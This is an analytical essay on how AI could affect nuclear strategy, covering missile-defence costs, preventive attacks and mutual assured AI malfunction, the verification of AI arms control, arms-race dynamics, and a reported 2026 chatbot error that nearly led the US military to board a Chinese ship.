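In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued that thousands of small interceptors in orbit, called Brilliant Pebbles, would be "cost effective at the margin", meaning that extra defences would cost less than the extra missiles needed to beat them. The US government cancelled the programme in 1993.

Pimpale thinks AI could achieve what Canavan and Teller hoped for, and illustrates this with round numbers. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender spends $10 for every dollar the attacker spends. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile still costs $1 million, the defender spends 10 cents.

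That illustration assumes a hundredfold cut, but Pimpale's general forecast for military hardware is a tenfold cut, which would leave the interceptor costing as much as the missile. Pimpale's evidence better supports a threefold to sixfold cut, which would leave the interceptor costing $1.7 million to $3.3 million. The illustration also assumes that every interceptor hits, that the defender knows what to shoot at, and that every interceptor is close enough to be useful.

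### Several shots at each warhead

Suppose 300 warheads are incoming and the defender fires three interceptors at each. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that all three miss is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. On average, 2.4 of the 300 warheads would get through, and the chance of stopping all 300 is about 9 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, the defender would have to fire five interceptors at each warhead, or 1,500 in all.

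The real American system is much weaker. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of success. Firing four at a warhead gives a 96 per cent chance of stopping it, but at that rate the United States would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads, and a single surviving submarine could fire dozens.

Interceptors could also all fail together, as the weapons in a first strike could. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival can defeat every interceptor, the average number of warheads that get through rises from 2.4 to about 17.

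Missile defence is more likely to work against an arsenal already reduced by a first strike. If 30 warheads are left and the defender takes three independent shots at each, there is a 79 per cent chance that none gets through. Pimpale has this case in mind, and concedes that a defence against an intact arsenal is probably still implausible.

Decoys increase the number of interceptors a defender needs. In space there is no air to slow a light object, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If each warhead travels with four decoys that the defender can't tell apart from it, 300 warheads become 1,500 targets, and firing three interceptors at each takes 4,500. The defender can avoid this by hitting the missile in its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when the engine is still burning and the decoys are still on board. But the interceptor then has to start close to the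 launch site, which for Russia or China usually means basing it in orbit.

### Why most orbiting interceptors are out of reach

An interceptor in low orbit can't hover over an enemy's missile field. It circles the Earth, and most of the time it is too far away to help. The number needed in orbit for each one within reach is roughly the area that the orbits cover divided by the area that one interceptor can defend:

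number in orbit per interceptor in reach = 4 × sin(L) × (R/r)²

Here L is the highest latitude covered, R is the Earth's radius (6,371 kilometres), and r is how far the interceptor can fly before the missile's engine stops, which is the interceptor's speed multiplied by the time it has. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026), a report for the think tank FPRI, uses an estimate of this kind that Canavan and Teller developed.

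One of their cases is a North Korean missile that burns for 100 seconds. If the defender takes 30 seconds to detect the launch and release an interceptor, the interceptor has 70 seconds to reach the missile. At 4 kilometres a second it can cover 280 kilometres, so the defender needs about 1,400 interceptors in orbit for each one in reach. Stopping four such missiles with one shot each would take over 5,000. If the missile burned for 190 seconds, as Stein and colleagues assume for China's silo missiles, the defender would need about 270 in orbit for each one in reach.

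The table applies these numbers to Pimpale's prices. The attacker spends $300 million on 300 single-warhead missiles. The last column gives the price per interceptor at which the defender would also spend $300 million.

| What the defender needs | Interceptors | Cost at $10 million each | Cost at $100,000 each | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shot at each missile | 300 | $3 billion | $30 million | $1 million |
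| Three shots at each | 900 | $9 billion | $90 million | $333,000 |
| Three shots at each warhead and at four decoys | 4,500 | $45 billion | $450 million | $67,000 |
| Three shots from orbit, 190-second burn | 243,000 | $2.4 trillion | $24 billion | $1,200 |
| Three shots from orbit, 100-second burn | 1.26 million | $12.6 trillion | $126 billion | $240 |

The orbital rows are for an attacker who fires all 300 missiles at once from one area. If the missiles were spread across a continent, different interceptors could reach them, so the defender would need fewer. Even then, savings in design work could not plausibly bring the cost of a guided spacecraft down to $1,200.

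### What Golden Dome would cost

In January 2025 President Trump ordered Golden Dome, an American missile defence programme that is to include interceptors in orbit. He said it would cost about $175 billion, take about three years and be close to 100 per cent effective. The administration has since raised its cost estimate to about $185 billion.

Independent estimates are far higher. *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), puts the cost of a system that broadly matches the order at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the 7,800 orbiting interceptors account for $743 billion of that. They would cost an average of $22 million each and last about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000. This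 would let the United States engage ten missiles at once, with two shots at each. CBO says Russia or China could overwhelm the system with their existing forces.

That comes to about $74 billion over 20 years for each missile the orbital layer can engage at once. Real intercontinental missiles cost far more than Pimpale's $1 million, so suppose a rival pays $100 million for each one, including its warhead and launcher. The defender would still spend about $740 for every dollar the rival spends.

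General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, answers that outside analysts are "not estimating what I'm building", according to the Reagan Foundation's *The End of Sanctuary*. He may be right, since the government has not published its design and CBO had to assume one. But a cheaper design would still face the same orbital constraints.

In *Golden Dome is a Trillion Dollar Gambit* (2025), Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute estimates the costs of six possible designs. A defence against long-range missiles would cost an estimated $2.4 trillion over 20 years if it were mainly space-based, but $406 billion if it were mainly ground-based. The space-based version would also protect allies around the world. Harrison's rule of thumb is that it takes about 1,000 interceptors in orbit to counter each missile in a salvo, compared with two to four on the ground.

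In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. The closest published figure is $3.6 trillion for Harrison's most ambitious design. But that design is meant to counter salvoes of hundreds of missiles, as well as drones, cruise missiles and aircraft, and it is one analyst's option, not a government plan. CBO's $1.2 trillion is a better figure for the limited defence that Winter-Levy describes. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Golden Dome Fact Sheet* (2026) reports a higher estimate from the American Enterprise Institute of over $6 trillion for an expansive boost-phase layer alone.

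Stein and colleagues get lower costs by deliberately favouring the defender. They assume that each interceptor costs $1.3 million before launch, the lowest estimate they could find and one they call unlikely. The kill vehicles (the part that hits the target) that the United States bought for its ground-based interceptors in 2010 cost about $60 million each in today's money. On Stein and colleagues' assumptions, a 4-kilometre-a-second interceptor costs about $4.3 million including launch. By the formula above, one shot at each of the 110 missiles in China's densest silo field would take over 29,000 interceptors. These would initially cost about $127 billion, or nearly $1.2 billion per Chinese missile, and replacements would add a fifth of the initial cost every year.

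### What AI could improve

AI could cut the price of the interceptors, which now account for most of the expense. In the older studies described in Defense News' *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025), launch made up about two fifths of the total. CBO now expects launch to make up less than 5 per cent, because it assumes new rockets will be much cheaper. The rest is mostly design, electronics and manufacture.

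Pimpale thinks 100,000 interceptors in orbit might cost only $20 billion, or $200,000 each including launch, while CBO's average is 110 times as much. Pimpale starts from a 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, which never went into production, and assumes that AI and mass production would reduce it by about another tenfold. Pimpale also assumes that each missile in a salvo from one place would require 10,000 interceptors in orbit, so the $20 billion system could stop ten missiles, at $2 billion each. This is far less favourable than the ratio in the illustration.

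The case for ground-based interceptors is stronger. Pimpale expects the cost of each interceptor to fall from $70 million to about $3 million, partly because a company like SpaceX could make one for a quarter of the price even without AI. One rocket could also carry many small kill vehicles. But a silo costs another $21 million, and because most of that is manual labour and materials, several interceptors would have to share a launcher.

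Better guidance would also save money. To keep the chance of missing a warhead below 1 per cent, a defender needs six interceptors that work 55 per cent of the time, but only three that work 80 per cent of the time. An improvement of this size seems plausible because the kill vehicles now in service are 1990s designs that depend heavily on software.

The most valuable improvement would be to tell warheads from decoys more reliably. AI could combine readings from many sensors to look for small differences in heat or motion. Pimpale also suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse that boils off a little of its surface, which would nudge a light decoy off course but hardly move a warhead. Winter-Levy doubts the software would have good enough training data, because rivals hide their decoys and could stage misleading missile tests.

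Faster decisions would reduce the number of orbital interceptors needed. FPRI's tables show that stopping four North Korean missiles with interceptors that fly at 8 kilometres a second would take 2,288 interceptors if release takes 45 seconds, and 958 if it takes 15. AI can't achieve all of this reduction. The American Physical Society's 2003 study of boost-phase defence assumed that clouds would hide a solid-fuel missile for its first 30 seconds, and that working out its direction would take another 15. Stein and colleagues think a 15-second release would require a breakthrough in sensors and leave practically no time for a human decision. The system might then attack a peaceful space launch.

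Faster interceptors would need fewer satellites, but each satellite would be much heavier. The Society's study used 4 kilometres a second as its standard case and warned of severe weight penalties at speeds much above 5. Its later editions, including one in 2025, made similar judgements. In Stein and colleagues' model, doubling the speed from 4 to 8 kilometres a second raises the weight of each satellite from 715 kilograms to 5,420. The system with the fastest interceptors has the fewest satellites but costs the most.

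### What the attacker could do more cheaply

The attacker's best reply to orbital interceptors may be a missile that burns faster. The physicist Richard Garwin told Canavan and Teller in 1990 that a solid-fuel missile could finish burning in 100 seconds if it were only 5 per cent heavier. The defender would need five times as many interceptors in orbit as for a 190-second burn. A report to an early panel on Reagan's missile defence plans reportedly found that the burn could be cut to 60 seconds by giving up less than a fifth of the payload. Against such a missile, the defender would need about 7,700 interceptors in orbit for each one within reach.

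An attacker could also use up the interceptors by firing cheap unarmed missiles, then launch the real ones through the gap. A submarine can do this without extra missiles, because it can fire about one a minute from the same spot. Or the attacker could shoot at the satellites. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that small ground-launched weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended Brilliant Pebbles, but Stein and colleagues think the anti-satellite missiles that Russia and China have tested cost much more than those in the study. Russia has also deployed lasers that can dazzle satellites. Pimpale expects anti-satellite weapons to be less of a threat after a first strike, when the rival would have few working launch sites and poor communications.

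Gliding hypersonic weapons can steer around ground-based interceptors, but they take up a lot of room on a missile. Russia's Sarmat can carry 16 ordinary warheads or three gliders, so an attacker that switched to gliders would have far fewer weapons to fire.

Some ways of delivering a bomb avoid missile defence altogether. Winter-Levy mentions Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, and bombs smuggled into the enemy's country in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled weapons deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Pimpale replies that Poseidon is unproven, threatens only coasts, and would be vulnerable to sonar and ordinary torpedoes. That is a fair answer about Poseidon, but it doesn't address smuggling. A government that feared losing its missile deterrent might accept the risk that someone would discover a hidden bomb.

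Winter-Levy says most experts think attackers still have a strong advantage over missile defences, and points to a paper by the physicist Laura Grego on how this contest is likely to go.

### How far costs would have to fall

If the attacker's missile costs $100 million and the defender uses CBO's design, the cost of the orbital layer would have to fall by a factor of about 740 for the defender to break even. The price Pimpale hopes for would cut it by a factor of 110, and the defender would still spend almost $7 for every dollar the attacker spends.

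Ground-based defence could become cheaper than the attack much sooner. Three $70 million interceptors cost $210 million, so against a single-warhead missile without decoys, cutting their price a little over twofold would be enough. If the missile also carried four decoys, the defender would fire 15 interceptors for $1.05 billion and need a ten- to elevenfold cut. Against three warheads, each with four decoys, the cut would have to be more than thirtyfold. These figures leave out silos. At $21 million per interceptor, silos for the 15 would cost $315 million, so the defender could not break even without cheaper launchers, however cheap the interceptors became.

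A very rich defender can afford to spend far more on defence than a very poor rival spends on missiles. The United States and South Korea together have a thousand times North Korea's income, so they could just about keep up at $740 of defence for every $1 of missiles if each side spent the same share of its income. They could not keep up with China at that ratio. China has already paid for the missiles it owns, and the United States would have to buy a defence against all of those before the cost of new ones began to matter.

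All of these thresholds apply only if the defender's costs fall and the attacker's do not. If AI made missiles, decoys and interceptors ten times cheaper for everyone, the ratio would not change. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, which supports missile defence, warns that as technology gets cheaper, North Korean and Iranian missiles and countermeasures may become as sophisticated as Russia's or China's.

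Whether cheaper production makes missile defence pay depends on how much further the leader's costs have fallen than the rival's, and therefore on the leader's lead time. If costs fell by 23 per cent a year, the pace needed for a tenfold cut by 2035, and the rival followed nine months behind, the leader's production costs would be only about 1.2 times lower than the rival's. A tenfold advantage would require a lead of about nine years. A shorter lead would be enough if costs fell much faster, as they might in an industrial explosion, but the leader would then have to build and launch its interceptors before the rival's costs fell too.

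## Arms races and preventive attack before a lead is secure

A state may go to war over an advantage that its rival doesn't have yet. If the rival looks likely to be far stronger in three years, fighting now can seem better than giving way later. Political scientists call this a preventive attack. In the late 1940s, some people in the leading countries recommended one because they expected the Soviet Union to catch up. With AI, the country that is behind may have the stronger motive, because it may expect the leader to pull further ahead.

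*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes how foreign governments might fear that the United States would use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling", and might attack to prevent it. This fear could grow as AI improves, even while nobody knows whether such a lead is technically possible. A country that is behind could therefore start a war over a lead that the United States would never have gained.

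### The follower's choice

Pruet and colleagues describe a simple scenario with two states. The leader in AI can race ahead or agree to keep the two roughly equal. The follower, which is permanently behind, can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI programme. If AI improves gradually as the leader puts in more resources, the follower loses more by attacking than by waiting. If AI improves abruptly and quickly gives the leader a decisive advantage, the follower has a much stronger reason to strike first. Gradual improvement is therefore more stabilising because it leaves time to respond.

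The follower's choice can be written as a rule. It should attack if:

chance that sabotage works × chance that the lead would prove decisive × loss from a decisive lead > cost of attacking

The numbers below are invented, with the loss from a decisive lead set at 100.

| | Gradual gains | Abrupt gains |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that sabotage works | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the lead would prove decisive | 5% | 50% |
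| Loss from a decisive lead | 100 | 100 |
| Expected loss avoided by attacking | 2.5 | 25 |
| Cost of attacking | 10 | 10 |
| Better choice | Wait | Attack |

With these numbers, the follower should attack once it thinks the lead has more than a 20 per cent chance of proving decisive. But the loss of 10 from attacking leaves out the risk of nuclear war. If a nuclear war would be three times as bad as domination, and the attack has a 10 per cent chance of starting one, the expected loss rises by 30 and the follower should wait in both cases. A cyberattack with a 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war would add only 3, so it would still be worth making in the abrupt case if it were as likely to succeed.

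A preventive attack works only if it stops the lead from becoming decisive. Destroying a data centre might delay the leader by only six months. Unless the follower uses that time to catch up or to protect its nuclear forces, it will have to decide again whether to attack once the leader has rebuilt.

The follower also has to guess the probabilities. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted as easily as aircraft or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. In the example, a follower that put the chance of a decisive lead at 50 per cent would attack even if the true figure were 5 per cent. Pruet and colleagues add a case between gradual and abrupt progress, "spiky AI", which is extraordinarily good in a few areas, such as hacking. A rival might easily mistake one spike for a general breakthrough.

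*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a similar calculation to argue that a race to AGI is less stable than a nuclear standoff. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the cost of the strike, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance of disarming the victim. With I = 10 and D = 300, that value must exceed 44 when π is 90 per cent, but 2,800 when π is 10 per cent. Waiting is therefore the safe choice when each side has a secure second strike. The paper assumes that the loser of an AGI race could not retaliate, so waiting would offer no safety. But a loser with nuclear submarines could still retaliate unless the winner's AI could find them.

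Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would attack, at least for now. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate a rival's programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Neither seems likely to go to war over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might alarm a government as much. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

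### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Their argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and they would not trust its promises to hold back.
2. Its rivals therefore watch its AI projects and prepare ways to sabotage them.
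3. If a project seems about to give one state control, the others disable it. They can begin by covertly degrading its training runs, and move on to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres.
4. Because every state expects this, none makes an open bid for dominance.

MAIM's name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. It therefore doesn't require a second-strike capability. The saboteur doesn't have to be identifiable either, since developers who expect sabotage from someone have a reason to slow down. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison also points to a difficulty, because the United States and China,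 unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack.

MAIM depends on data centres staying visible and vulnerable. Its advocates want governments to build them far from cities, agree on ways to inspect them, explain which actions would provoke which kinds of sabotage, and avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals become alarmed. This would require a state to leave some of its most valuable industry open to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability when they limited their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but each kept an arsenal that could punish the other for cheating.

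Data centres are possible targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, neither of which has nuclear weapons.

### Objections to MAIM, and the replies

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could not reliably detect the right projects. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but a better algorithm may matter more. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less computing than its American rivals. Dozens of sites may share the work, and a breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it. Spying can itself cause a crisis, or help the spying country in the race. False alarms and missed threats are both dangerous. China might provoke an attack by stockpiling chips for an ordinary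 cloud service, or it might develop a powerful new kind of model without anyone noticing.

Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a rival has 100 large data centres and one of them is running a dangerous project. If analysts have a 90 per cent chance of recognising it, and wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the others, they will suspect about six sites on average. Each suspected site has only about a 15 per cent chance of being the right target.

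Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve visibility. They also say that most projections give rivals months or years to react once AI has taken over its own development. This is a good case for inspections, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage would work before inspections existed.

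Critics also say that MAIM lacks a clear threshold. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney contrast it with nuclear deterrence, where everyone can recognise an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development. They add that a threshold can deter without being exact. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test the limit.

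Full autonomy may be too late a threshold, since automating 90 per cent of research is already enough to make it ten times as fast. Delaney warns in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a leader could advance in steps so small that none seemed worth a war. A lower threshold would give more warning, but would also cover more of the ordinary research that companies do.

Dispersed computing could make sabotage harder over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that algorithms and chips would keep improving under MAIM, and that developers would get better at training models across many sites. Developers might eventually not need the giant data centres that make good targets. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and that protecting them would take time and money away from research. Their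 answer is reasonable for the period they have in mind, since they expect MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

The objection about escalation is harder to answer. If laboratories learned to resist hackers and saboteurs, a rival could stop them only with missiles, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine it striking the wrong data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a bid for total dominance is itself the aggressive act, and that starting with mild sabotage would give both sides time to negotiate. But a government whose data centres were under attack might not accept that its own research was the first act of aggression.

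Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND question whether the threat of sabotage would deter a state from racing, since the state loses much the same thing whether it stops its programme or has it sabotaged. Suppose winning is worth 100, sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of success, and the victim also loses data centres worth 10. Racing is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12, which is better than stopping and getting nothing. If stopping also brought an agreement worth 30, with the rival stopping too, it would be the better choice, so most of the deterrence in this example comes from the agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja do want MAIM to lead to such agreements, and argue that it could slow a determined racer by forcing it to spend money on protection.

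Delaney has estimated how likely MAIM is. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent, though the result would be 51 per cent if all three were 80 per cent. The estimates are personal judgements, and he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back.

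Other proposals rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to survive whatever happens on the way to AGI, including by learning to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. Under the attack rule, resilience lowers the chance that a rival's lead would prove decisive, and assurance lowers the loss a follower expects.

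Assurances are hard to make believable, however, because a state with a decisive lead could break its word without much fear of punishment. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build replacement systems that lack this rule. China would still need a way to verify that the systems had been trained this way.

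### What a threatened nuclear state can do

Instead of attacking the leader or trusting it, a follower with nuclear weapons can try to make sure that enough of them would survive a first strike. The most obvious way is to build more. If the leader can destroy a share q of the follower's N warheads, N × (1 − q) survive on average, so the follower needs S / (1 − q) warheads to have an average of S survive.

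Suppose China wants 60 warheads to survive, which is what it would have if it lost 90 per cent of its 600.

| Share the leader can destroy | Warheads needed for 60 to survive |
|---|---|
| 80% | 300 |
| 90% | 600 |
| 95% | 1,200 |
| 98% | 3,000 |
| 99% | 6,000 |

If the share of China's arsenal that the leader could destroy rose from 90 to 95 per cent, China would have to double its arsenal to keep the same number of surviving warheads. If each additional missile carried one warhead and cost $100 million in all, the extra 600 would cost $60 billion. An increase to 6,000 would cost $540 billion. If the leader could also shoot down half of the surviving warheads, China would need twice as many again. China could therefore offset modest improvements in counterforce by building more missiles, but offsetting a near-perfect strike this way would be very expensive.

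China could save money by putting several warheads on each missile. More warheads would then survive on average, but each missile would be a more valuable target, giving the leader a stronger reason to strike first in a crisis.

Fewer constraints now stand in the way of a nuclear build-up. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). China was never a party to the treaty. If China built 600 more warheads because it feared American AI, Russia and the United States might both respond, even if the AI turned out to be less capable than China had feared.

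New weapons also take a long time to build. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and should finish it in 2031. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that if AI greatly speeds up science, a state that needs this long to change its forces might never get ahead of new ways to defeat them. The state's own AI might find weaknesses in its deterrent without finding any practical way to fix them.

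Dispersal is much faster. A state can send more missile trucks out of their garrisons and more submarines to sea within days or weeks, although keeping them there wears out crews and equipment. Raising the alert level is the fastest option. If commanders can launch as soon as they detect an attack, the missiles may be gone before the attacker's warheads arrive, however accurate those warheads are. A higher alert level also increases the risk of launching by mistake.

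Rendall and colleagues think weaker states losing ground might even automate the decision to launch, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. A frightened state has time to build submarines if AI improves gradually, whereas abrupt progress leaves it able only to scatter its forces, raise their alert level or attack.

### What inspectors can count

Arms control can slow a build-up if each side can check that the other is complying. Nuclear inspectors have had physical things to measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the SS-20 and the SS-25, two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, because their warheads were arranged differently.

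AI has no equivalent of the neutron test. Researchers are trying to work out what neural networks do from their internal structure, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods don't yet give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. An inspector standing next to the computer that holds a model might still not know whether the model was designing medicines or ways to find submarines.

| What an inspector wants to know | Nuclear forces | AI |
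|---|---|---|
| How much equipment is there? | Satellites and inspectors can count silos, submarines and bombers | Satellites can show buildings, power and cooling, and inspectors could count chips |
| What can it do? | Flight tests and physical measurements reveal a good deal | Tests are imprecise, and the same model may have civilian and military uses |
| Could the other side have hidden copies? | Each warhead needs special material and a factory | A model is a file that its owner can copy |
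| Who has to cooperate? | Governments | Governments and private companies |
| How fast does it change? | Over years or decades | Over months |

Estimates of computing capacity are still rough. The upper end of Epoch AI's estimate for the Chinese data centre at Horinger was about four times the lower end. With no better evidence, a treaty limit on chips would be useless. On-site inspectors could produce much better estimates, and Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest ways to verify where chips are.

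Even an accurate count of chips would leave out improvements in software. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a task every year, 100,000 chips could do as much after three years as 800,000 can today. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit on chips, and Fujimoto and Benz note that AI may change faster than negotiators can agree. Pruet and colleagues also worry that AI could make an important military discovery inside a small data centre without any sign to outsiders.

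These difficulties make it more practical to limit large training sites than to limit the knowledge stored in models. States could agree to declare their largest data centres, admit inspectors, and warn each other before unusually large training runs. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and favour confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without setting limits. These measures could make false alarms less likely, though they would not stop a state that had decided to cheat.

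### Is it an arms race?

In CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre objects to calling the competition an arms race, because "AI is not a weapon". Like Ding and Dafoe, he compares AI to electricity. Countries may be racing to adopt it throughout their economies, and the winners may gain much military power, as Europe did from industrialisation. Between 1790 and 1900, Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter to 62 per cent, while China's fell from about a third to 6 per cent. Scharre still thinks the competition is dangerous, because states that believe they are in a race may skip safety tests.

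Scharre's distinction is useful, but an economic competition can include an arms race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars accept this for military uses of AI. In an arms race, rivals rapidly build up their forces in response to each other, so an analyst can check for one by asking how fast spending is growing, what it pays for, and whether a rival's actions are driving it.

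Spending on AI is growing fast, and the record size for an AI data centre has been more than tripling every year. But most of the money is commercial. Pruet and colleagues report that private AI investment in the United States exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and that the largest American cloud companies were spending several times as much on AI infrastructure in 2025. By comparison, the Pentagon's budget for all research, development and testing in 2025 was about $140 billion. Companies don't usually separate the cost of developing AI from the cost of serving customers, so nobody can say how much of this spending would have happened without a rivalry with China.

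American politicians talk as though they are in a race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum associate racing with two priorities, refusing to slow down and trying to slow competitors. The US government's moves in November 2026 against China's use of American technology fit the second.

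The evidence about China is more mixed. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Its largest data centres are far smaller than America's, but this is weak evidence of its intentions because it can't get enough advanced chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that the many models anyone could download were a sign that there was no race, because a country in a race would keep its models secret. This may be changing, as CNAS reports that Beijing has announced draft export controls that could signal a retreat from open models.

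So the term "arms race" fits American rhetoric and export policy better than it fits the spending, and it fits the United States better than China. It would fit both countries much better if either began building weapons mainly in response to the other's AI.

### Whether racing pays

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, advocates of racing assume that AGI is possible soon, that sole control of it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's safety depends on who gets that advantage, and that other countries are racing or soon will be. Advocates add that AGI could bring cures and economic growth sooner, and that safety researchers need the most advanced models to study. If all this is right, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

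Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this underestimates the dangers of racing and overestimates what the winner would gain. Racing makes preventive war and human loss of control over AI more likely. If racing doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. The winner might also not get far enough ahead to dominate anyone, because rivals can steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

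They illustrate the argument with rough scores for each outcome.

| Outcome for one country | Score according to advocates of racing | Score after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

They intend only the order of the scores to matter. Even with their changes, a country that can't influence its rival never does worse by racing, and does better if the rival races. Their case against racing therefore depends on whether restraint makes the rival less likely to race.

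Treating the scores as exact shows how large that influence must be for restraint to be the better choice. Suppose the rival has a chance b of racing if the country races, and a chance a if it doesn't. Racing is then worth 3 − 2b and restraint 3 − 3a, so restraint is better if a is less than two thirds of b. For example, if American racing gives China an 80 per cent chance of racing and American restraint cuts this to 40 per cent, racing is worth 1.4 to the United States and restraint 1.8. If the chance is 80 per cent either way, racing is still worth 1.4 but restraint is worth only 0.6.

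If Rendall and colleagues are right that China hasn't yet committed to a race, the United States may still be able to influence its choice. The United States would have less influence if China came to believe it was seeking a decisive lead, because China would then have a reason to race, to build more nuclear weapons, or to attack the data centres while it still could.

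## Escalation once armed forces rely on AI

A crisis between nuclear powers can grow into a war that neither side planned. A country that hopes to exploit a lead in AI therefore has to consider how its own AI systems and its rival's would affect a confrontation. If those systems make mistakes more likely, or leave leaders less time to correct them, the lead may be too dangerous to use. In at least one reported case, in the spring of 2026, an AI error brought the US military close to boarding a Chinese ship.

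### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported, in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* on 18 September, that the US military nearly intercepted a Chinese ship during the war with Iran. They cited four anonymous sources. An intelligence report circulating in the military said that the ship, which was in the Middle East, was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept it. Two of the sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of those two and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air (CNN, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War*, 2026). Shortly before the operation, officials checked the report more closely, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off.

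Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the analyst used AI twice. The analyst first asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest, and the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the false conclusion. The analyst then had AI turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which made them look like ordinary analysis. The analyst didn't notice the error, and commanders began preparing to board the ship before anyone had traced the claim to its source.

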